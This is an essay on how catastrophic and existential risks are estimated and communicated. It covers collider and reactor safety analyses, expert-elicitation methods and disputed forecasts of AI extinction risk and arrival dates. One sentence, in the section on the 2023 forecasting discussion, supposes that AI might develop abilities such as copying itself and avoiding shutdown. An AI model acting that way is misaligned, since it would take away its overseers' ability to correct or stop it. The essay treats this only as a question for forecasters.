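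These rates give only a rough idea of how often a physics safety report fails, since such a report is checked more than a typical paper. But experts in the physical sciences have made large mistakes even when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity heats its interior. His theory was incomplete, which is harder to detect than an arithmetical error.

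The RHIC analysis had a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, a lower limit than the original analysis gave. An unsound argument for safety can therefore have a true conclusion, though the corrected figure depends on a complex model of how planets form.

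The risk if the argument fails is harder to estimate, partly because arguments fail in different ways. Suppose 99 in 100 flaws in such reports are slips that leave the chance of disaster at practically zero, and the other is a mistaken theory that leaves it at 1%. The chance of disaster if the report is flawed is then 1 in 10,000. A reviewer can make some progress by listing the possible flaws and estimating the risk of disaster under each. The probabilities of those flaws would still be judgements, particularly the chance that an accepted theory is wrong.

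In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano tried to reduce this dependence on one theory in a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, using a series of arguments that each covered cases in which the earlier ones failed. They first argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and then those already made by cosmic rays would also have been dangerous. If they could lose their charge as well, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

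If three arguments each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be 1 in a billion. But if there were also a 1-in-100,000 chance of a mistake that undermined all three, the chance of total failure would be at least 1 in 100,000. A reviewer should therefore look for assumptions that the arguments share.

The study gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Given any realistic chance of error in such an estimate, the overall risk is practically the same whether the figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

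Ord and his co-authors calculated how low a risk of disaster the LHC's operators would have needed to demonstrate. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster given that failure had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. This is a fair criticism of the LHC safety report as a complete risk assessment, but it isn't evidence that the collider was dangerous. They recommended that other people repeat the calculations independently and that a team of critics argue that the risk is real.

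### The reactor study that was too sure of itself

Engineers had met the same problem with nuclear power. By 1975, American commercial reactors of the main types had run for a combined 200 years or so without a core meltdown. That record alone could rule out only meltdown rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year, at 95% confidence. To estimate smaller risks, about 60 people led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, spent three years on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

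The team used fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure and work backwards through its possible causes. If a cooling system fails only when two pumps both break, the analyst multiplies the pumps' failure probabilities. If a break in either of two pipes would cause the failure, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. The team also used event trees, which start from an initial fault and follow what might happen next.

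Multiplying failure probabilities gives the probability of a joint failure only if the failures are independent. If they are, two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from fires that destroy both, the pumps fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion per year, with 100 plants in operation. They thought their accident probabilities could be wrong by about a factor of five in either direction. Critics doubted this, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a seven-member review.

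Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't determine whether the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much. It had too little data, flawed statistics and an inadequate treatment of failures with a common cause. They also weren't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. But the study had also made many cautious assumptions and given no credit for people's ability to improvise during an accident. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Norman Rasmussen, the study's director, agreed about the uncertainty.

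Understating uncertainty can also make a risk look smaller. Suppose an analyst's median estimate of an accident's probability is one in a million, and her uncertainty is lognormal. The probability she should use for the accident is the mean of her distribution. If her 90% range extends a factor of 5 either side of the median, the mean is 1.6 in a million. With the same median and a range that extends a factor of 50 either side, the mean is 17 in a million, about ten times as high.

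Science Applications, Inc.'s later *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* judged that the Reactor Safety Study's mean risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13. According to the campaign group WISE International, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable.

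Lewis and colleagues nonetheless thought fault trees and event trees were sound and wanted the regulator to use them more. The study had shown that small leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the risk, and this finding could help the regulator choose what to inspect. One of the reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by operating experience. For events without a good record, the reviewers recommended mapping how an accident could happen and stating the limits of knowledge, without pressure to put numbers on everything.

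The reviewers also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders couldn't check it properly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of their findings, the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded good criticisms. Both faults make it more likely that an error in an argument goes unnoticed.

### Ways to estimate the risk

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compares ten methods, including fault trees, and reviews published probabilities for 13 kinds of hazard that might cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The table summarises what each method requires and its main weakness.

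| Method | What it requires | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from humanity's place in history | Assumptions about how many people will ever live, or for how long | Small changes in the assumptions give very different answers |
| Base rates and simple models | Records of past events, smaller events or near misses | Conditions change, and records may omit the worst cases |
| Fault trees | Detailed knowledge of a system and its failure rates | Analysts miss causes or treat linked failures as independent |
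| Bayesian networks (diagrams of how events affect each other's probabilities) | A probability for every link | With little data, the modeller's starting assumptions dominate |
| Large scientific models | A good existing model and people who understand it | Most such models aren't designed for extreme outcomes |
| One person's judgement | An informed person | Overconfidence and unstated reasoning |
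| Surveys of experts | Many people who judge independently | The experts may share a bias |
| Weighting people by past accuracy, as in some forecasting tournaments | Questions with known or early answers | Nobody can test people on unprecedented events |
| Structured discussion | Organisers, time and a varied group | People may feel pressure to agree |
| Prediction markets | Traders and a way to pay them | Nobody can collect a payout after extinction |

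People who use the same simple model can still disagree widely about a risk. Two groups estimated the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

A short record can easily miss a rare event, which limits the use of base rates even though they seem more objective. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century. Counting near misses gives an analyst more data. Some catastrophes can't appear in any human record, because nobody would have survived to write it. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same bias in the collider argument.

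In the review, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's judgement, without direct reference to specific data, models or arguments. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, had already complained that no estimate of the risk of human extinction came from a rigorous method.

Beard and colleagues found no method that was best overall, but thought researchers should make more use of structured discussion. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator collects experts' estimates and reasons, shares them anonymously, and lets everyone revise. Experts who give extreme answers must justify them. In the newer IDEA protocol, experts discuss their disagreements directly and then submit final estimates anonymously.

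An interviewer can also get more considered answers by challenging experts' first responses. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, and many rejected the idea. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and had them describe the properties such a disease would need. Afterwards only one still thought it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be enough. However, challenging only those who say "impossible" could also push the estimates upwards.

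### Baum's reply

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute responded that researchers need separate evidence on how severe an event would be. He writes the probability of an existential catastrophe as P₁ × P₂, where P₁ is the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the chance that this event would be severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. For example, if the chance of a nuclear war this century were 10% and the chance of such a war ending civilisation were 5%, the result would be 0.5%. Historians and engineers may be able to help estimate P₁, but estimating P₂ requires different expertise because it depends on how well survivors would cope.

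Studies also differ in how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Beard's team set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, while others require extinction. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, an online commentary on Baum's paper, adds that researchers may not know where the threshold lies. For example, nobody knows whether civilisation could recover if a war killed 99% of people.

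In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum also points out that, of the ten methods Beard's team rated, the easier ones generally give poorer results. Adapting a large scientific model scored highest for quality and lowest for ease of use, while arguments from humanity's place in history were rated easy to use but very weak. Weighting people's judgments by their past accuracy is an exception, because Beard's team rated it hard to do and no better than an ordinary survey.

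Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted a trade-off but thought researchers could still make easy improvements. Their original review had found that people repeated poor estimates when better ones existed, and left out their reasoning or uncertainty, which would have taken little effort to include.

### Scoring the experts with Cooke's method

Roger Cooke developed the best-known way to weight experts by accuracy and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert typically gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The organisers then give each expert two scores.

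The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall in the right places. An expert's percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the expected shares are pᵢ and the actual shares are sᵢ, the mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

If the expert is calibrated, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The organisers use this to calculate the expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

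The information score measures how sharp the expert's distributions are. The organisers choose a range wide enough to contain every expert's answers and compare the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over it. If the expert gives probability pᵢ to band i, which covers a share rᵢ of the range, the score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), averaged over the questions.

Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions, each about a quantity between 0 and 100. The cautious expert's percentiles are typically 20, 50 and 80, and the confident expert's are 45, 50 and 55.

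| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four bands | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.0002 |
| Share of the weight | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The confident expert gets almost no weight because half of the true values fell outside her 90% intervals, even though her answers were nearly eight times as informative. The organisers often exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. They can choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. The final forecast is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

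Weights fitted to the seed questions tend to do well on those questions, so it is fairer to test them out of sample, by calculating the weights from some of the questions and scoring the combined forecast on the others. Beard and colleagues report that multiple studies have found Cooke's method more accurate than simple averaging, but they also refer readers to a critical comment by Robert Clemen. An out-of-sample test can at most show that skill carries over to similar questions.

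The value of seed questions as a proxy for a catastrophe therefore depends on which part of the estimate they test. A volcanologist who gives good intervals for past eruptions has shown some skill relevant to how often large eruptions happen (Baum's P₁), but none at predicting whether farming would survive one (part of P₂). For AI, the organisers could ask about the next year's technical milestones, but Beard's team saw no obvious way to establish how success on such questions relates to success on long-range ones. In the persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

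Cooke's method also barely tests the probabilities that catastrophe estimates depend on, which are one in 1,000 or smaller. With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert expects one true value to fall below her 5th percentile. That result provides almost no information about whether events she calls one in 1,000 happen that often. The method can expose experts who are badly overconfident about ordinary quantities, which is a good reason to trust them less elsewhere, but passing it doesn't show that an expert can reliably judge the risk of extinction.

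### How far apart the estimates remain

Well-informed people have still given very different estimates after long discussions. At the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For catastrophes that need not kill everyone, the medians were 20% and 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others.

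The gap in percentage points was widest for AI. A reader's comment under the announcement gives the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. It contrasts these with Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of about 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. Ord's estimates cover 2021 to 2120 and include disasters that humanity might survive but never recover from. He considered engineered pandemics much more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters ranked them the other way round, so someone choosing which of those two risks to work on would get opposite advice.

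Participants who gave a high risk for one danger tended to give high risks for the others too, which suggests that general attitudes affected the answers as well as knowledge of each subject. The choice of participants may also have affected the answers. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

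In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a smaller and more intensive discussion between 11 people concerned about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debating, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours each and the concerned group 31. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

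| Median estimate | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussion | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the discussion | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI has at least one of several very bad effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

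Follow-up surveys confirmed that the 22 participants understood each other's arguments, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Both groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The groups' estimates were fairly close on a much broader question, which covered the next 1,000 years and included large falls in population or well-being.

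Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their views the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Near-term evidence will probably settle only a small part of this disagreement unless someone finds better questions.

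The formula for argument failure also applies here. A sceptic who says 0.12% but sees a 5% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right should raise her estimate to 1.1%, about nine times as high. A member of the concerned group who gives the sceptics' figure the same weight should lower his estimate only from 20% to 19%. The lower figure is far more sensitive to doubt, so a person who holds it needs much stronger reasons for dismissing the other side. The 5% also needs a justification, so nobody can raise the estimate just by naming a large number.

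Combining the two groups' estimates doesn't settle the probability either, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. If someone reports only a combined figure, readers can't see that the choice of method can change it sixfold.

### Asking about very small probabilities

The format in which people state a probability can affect the number even more than their opinions do. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public about extinction, asking some for percentages and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". According to a comment on the institute's announcement, answers given as odds were six orders of magnitude lower, a difference that would turn a 1% risk into 1 in 100 million.

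As with the AI Impacts questions about dates, the format may influence people's answers. People usually see percentages between about 5 and 95, on subjects such as elections, and see odds when reading about lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but extremely unlikely", but has no definite number in mind, may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. Another commenter suspected that the unlikely events shown as examples had a larger effect than the odds format, and suggested testing this by varying the examples.

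An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this effect because many of the experts already had carefully formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times weaker for them and still change their answers by a factor of 1,000. Without a similar experiment on experts and superforecasters, nobody can tell how much of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI reflects how the question was asked.

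Organisers could ask each person the question in both formats and show them any contradiction. Before asking for a number, they could also ask whether extinction is more or less likely than each of several rare events with known frequencies. Consistent answers would show that people have a definite belief about the risk, though the belief could still be wrong.

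## Publishing and using forecasts with care

Most people who act on a forecast never see the survey or model behind it. They hear one sentence in a speech or read a headline, so they depend on what the forecaster chose to put there.

### What to publish with a date

Suppose that in October 2026 a forecaster believes the earlier lognormal distribution, with a median of 10 years, a sigma of 1 and a 10% chance of "never". She could publish a bare date, such as "Human-level AI will arrive in 2038". She could also publish a statement like this:

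> "I am forecasting when AI will be able to do any job people do entirely by computer, at least as well and for no more money. A panel of five economists, named below, will judge whether it can. My median is early 2038, with a 10% chance by late 2029. My 50% interval runs from 2032 to 2053, and I give a 10% chance that it never happens. These are my own judgements, based mainly on trends in the length of tasks AI can complete. They allow for war and for government limits on AI. The early dates depend on computing power growing as fast as it does now. A year ago my median was 2041, and I moved it because AI improved at programming faster than I expected. A company that develops AI pays for a third of my research."

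She gives a 50% interval because her 80% interval has no upper end. She states that her forecast already allows for war and government limits, so readers don't need to add time for them, although they would need to for the AI Impacts dates. She also gives her earlier median and the reason it changed, so readers can tell whether the change came from news about AI or from a new method. Her last sentence doesn't show that her forecast is biased, but readers can use it to decide where to look for bias.

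If she has room for only one line, she could say "even odds by 2038, a one-in-ten chance by 2029 and a one-in-ten chance that it never happens". This takes a few seconds longer to read than the date alone, but it rules out the most common misreadings.

Many readers misread the AI Futures Project's forecasts even though the project already publishes most of these items, including definitions, full distributions and a log of Kokotajlo's medians since 2018. Its *Q2 5 2026 timelines update* also states what the forecasts assume about government action.

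### How readers take a named year

In the Forethought essay, Ord says academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people take it as the moment they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If the year passes without the event, the public may dismiss the people who named it and everyone who shares their concerns. He expects some of this in 2027. He gives no survey evidence, but the press coverage of *AI 2027* is a partial test of his claim.

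In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end. TechCentral.ie said that AI would now learn to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. The Independent reported that Kokotajlo considered his new date very uncertain, but the AI Futures Project lists that article among those that compared the wrong quantities.

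These articles support the first part of Ord's claim, because they treated 2027 as a firm date that an expert had postponed. They appeared a year before 2027 began, so the revision alone made news. They don't yet support the second part. Journalists still called Kokotajlo a leading expert, and nobody can tell how much the date will hurt his reputation until 2027 has passed. A handful of articles, several of which the group singled out for their mistakes, also can't show how most readers understood the scenario.

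Corrections did little to help. The clarifying note in *AI 2027* had been online for about six weeks when these articles came out. The AI Futures Project contacted the publications it thought had made errors, but only one replied, and it denied making any. Some articles had also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings, which the group's website showed by default. The website already labeled these settings as Lifland's, but the group then switched the default to Kokotajlo's. Changing what people see first probably works better than adding an explanation, and people saw the title of *AI 2027* first.

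### False alarms and late warnings

A forecaster who fears being discredited may name a later date than she believes, or say nothing. Whether that caution is justified depends on the costs. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion. It is worth taking if the chance of the event is above 5%. Now suppose that a false alarm also leads people to ignore later warnings, which costs another $2 billion. If p is the probability of the event, the warning is worthwhile when

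20p > 1 + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 3/22, or about 14%. The risk to her credibility nearly triples the threshold, but she should still give the warning if she thinks the chance is 20%.

A forecaster can lose less credibility over a warning that doesn't come true if she gives a probability instead of a single date. She looks wrong if she says "2030" and nothing happens, but "a 20% chance by 2030" tells her audience that the event probably won't happen by then.

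Sarma and colleagues describe both kinds of error in AI policy. If governments prepare too late, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If they regulate too early, the rules may favour large companies over start-ups, restrict freely available models and discourage research that nobody will know was missing. Those losses are spread out and hard to measure, so policymakers can easily overlook them. Sarma and colleagues add that pointing to a large enough catastrophe makes almost any precaution look worthwhile, which was also a problem in the dispute over pandemics.

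### Words and ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives fixed meanings to words for probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", according to the quality and consistency of the evidence.

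The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities words such as "very likely" conveyed. On average, the answers were closer to 50% than the official meanings, even when readers could consult the IPCC's scale. A later study found the same pattern in many countries. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

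The IPCC's scale is also too coarse for global catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% risk of human extinction and a one-in-a-billion risk, though a government should respond to them very differently.

Readers may misunderstand a forecast even when it includes a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) report that this bewildered experts, who would call someone an optimist only at about a thousandth of that figure. A forecaster can help readers by comparing her number with a familiar risk or saying what action she thinks it would justify.

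The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a different approach from the IPCC. It describes it as plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply by 2030, without choosing between these outcomes. The wide range suits the disagreement among forecasters and avoids false precision. But a minister can't tell from it whether a sharp acceleration has a 5% or a 50% chance, and almost no outcome could prove it wrong. The report could have kept the whole range and included the spread of the experts' own probabilities for each outcome.

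### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They accept such forecasts as academic work, and they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They object to basing policy on them because they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Their example is a ban on freely available AI models, which would harm people who benefit from them now.

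Estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction rest on judgement. No past event closely resembles such an extinction, so forecasters can't rely on records of similar cases, as insurers do with accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact by combining physics with data on thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters' judgements therefore differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave probabilities from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

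Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't support an estimate of a very rare event. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never says less than 1%. If the two forecasters answer different questions, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one got the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

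The difficulty is smaller than these numbers imply. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and the log score needs only about 100,000 forecasts. Only about 1,000 of those would be about events with a chance below 1%, and the judge could ask just those. A tournament of rare events could therefore expose someone who routinely says 1% when the true chance is one in a million. If none of the events in 300 such questions happened, the evidence against her would be about 20 to 1. But that evidence would be about how she treats rare events in general, and she might still be right about AI.

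They suspect that most estimates of the risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would increase the risk.

Aryeh Englander objected to that last claim in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, he asked, how can they be confident that restrictions would increase it? He also thought that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but it doesn't show that leaving AI unrestricted is safe.

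A government that decides against a restriction has also made a judgement about the risk. A researcher commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter therefore proposed starting from the decision and asking what probability would change it. Suppose a measure is justified if the risk of extinction is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3% are both above that, so the groups' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold is 1%, the decision depends on which group is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full.

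In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future anyway and that numbers make those claims clearer than words such as "negligible". She noted that Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some news articles were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded 13 days later. This example shows the value of updating a numerical forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of that kind of event.

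Her other example is about AI. A person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, then raises it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that they had thought 1% likely. If these numbers cover the same period, they are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it imply an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The error supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had described the risk only as "negligible" and then "concerning".

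Narayanan and Kapoor accept Bayesian probabilities, which express degrees of belief, but object to governments using poorly supported ones. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) missed this point when it dismissed their essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. A low estimate needs as much support as a high one when a government relies on it. A single figure can't justify a policy, whether it is 3% used to support a costly restriction or 0.38% used to support doing nothing.

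### Showing the reasoning

Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with an explanation of its method and evidence. They praise the persuasion tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only combined numbers. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict AI catastrophe to submit formal models to peer-reviewed journals instead of relying on long chains of argument in blogs and podcasts.

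Published reasoning is useful even to readers who reject the forecast, as titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model showed. Forecasters could also use one another's models more. One forecaster looked for mentions of four well-known quantitative models in the report on the 2023 discussion between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI. He found only two, both of a podcast appearance by one model's author.

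Peer review is slow for this subject. The 2023 AI Impacts survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, which would have left journal readers little time to use a forecast about 2026. Review also misses some errors, as the correction to Marani's epidemic estimates showed. Forecasters can publish at once and pay critics to look for mistakes before a journal accepts the work. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of independent testing for influential AI models, which usually come from a single person or team.

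### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AI forecasts as aids to scenario planning. Governments could prepare for AI that arrives early, late or in an unexpected form, just as military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Some preparations, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are useful in every case.

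They also recommend choosing in advance what evidence would prompt a government to reconsider its plans. Their examples include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against automatic "trip wires", because AI has already passed professional exams and other striking milestones without much change in policy. The two recommendations are compatible if meeting the trigger starts a review with a deadline and leaves the response open. Someone still has to define "automating more than half" before it happens, or officials will argue about whether the trigger has been met.

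Different policies need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI has been shown to be capable of, even before its release, and would base help for workers on observed job losses. But retraining and unemployment schemes take years to set up, so governments would have to build them before the losses appear.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, which contains some factual errors. It states that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, but most of that change had happened by August. It also states that the AI Impacts question about full automation of labour requires economic deployment, but the question was only about when machines could do the work. Neither error undermines the report's advice on planning.

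### When a forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies began to use it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast that AI will arrive soon could likewise attract money and researchers, and so make AI arrive sooner.

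Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if a government does nothing and 15% if it acts. The government acts only when the published probability is above 20%. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the government acts and the chance falls to 15%. If she publishes 15%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 30%. Either number is wrong once she publishes it. She can avoid this by publishing both numbers, along with the condition for each. The government can then also see that acting would halve the risk, which it can't learn from either number alone.

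Forecasters may also depend on the organisations whose progress they predict. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of AI companies, although their examples concern benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people forecast scores on benchmarks including FrontierMath, which OpenAI, one of the competing companies, had funded.

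AI companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up their research, so an outsider who refuses all contact with them has to guess. Companies looking for investors and organisations raising money to prevent AI disasters both gain if people expect powerful AI soon, so both can be sources of bias. Forecasters from the two kinds of organisation may also know each other and make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

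### Hedging across dates

Ord uses his broad distribution to argue that people who want AI's arrival to go well should prepare for several dates. He thinks governments and academics should give extra weight to an early arrival, because they are least prepared for it. But he suspects that AI safety specialists may already be doing too little to prepare for a late one. By 2035, different companies may lead the field and different politicians be in power, so plans that depend on today's leaders could be useless.

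Some valuable work, such as founding a research field or writing a book, takes years to have an effect. Ord estimates about five years for a book, and he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the risk reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. The reduction would be half for a milestone that someone thinks has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. Ord also accepts that work done now may be worth more because few people are doing it. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

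One reader replied online that most people should nevertheless focus on early dates. He thought this focus would generally do little harm if AI arrived late. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify racing ahead.

The division of effort depends on leverage, meaning how much a given amount of work would help if AI arrived in a certain period. Suppose a funder divides a budget between projects, each of which helps only if AI arrives in one particular period. Suppose also that each doubling of the money for a period brings the same added benefit, in proportion to its leverage. If pᵢ is the probability of arrival in period i, wᵢ the leverage and xᵢ the share of the budget, the funder maximises

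Σ pᵢwᵢ ln xᵢ.

The money is best divided when an extra dollar would do equal good in every period, so pᵢwᵢ/xᵢ is the same for all of them. Each period's share is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage. The table uses Kokotajlo's probabilities from early 2026 and invented values for leverage.

| Arrival | Probability (and share if leverage is equal) | Share if leverage is 4, 2, 1 and 1 | Share if leverage is 4, 2, 3 and 3 |
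|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 51% | 38% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 32% | 24% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 6% | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% | 11% | 25% |

In the middle case, early work has much more leverage, and half the budget goes to preparing for arrival before 2029, even though Kokotajlo gives that only a 28% chance. In the last column, slow projects such as new research fields triple the leverage of work for late dates, and 38% of the budget goes to preparing for arrival after January 2033. Ord and the reader who favoured early dates could therefore accept the same probabilities and still divide the money differently.

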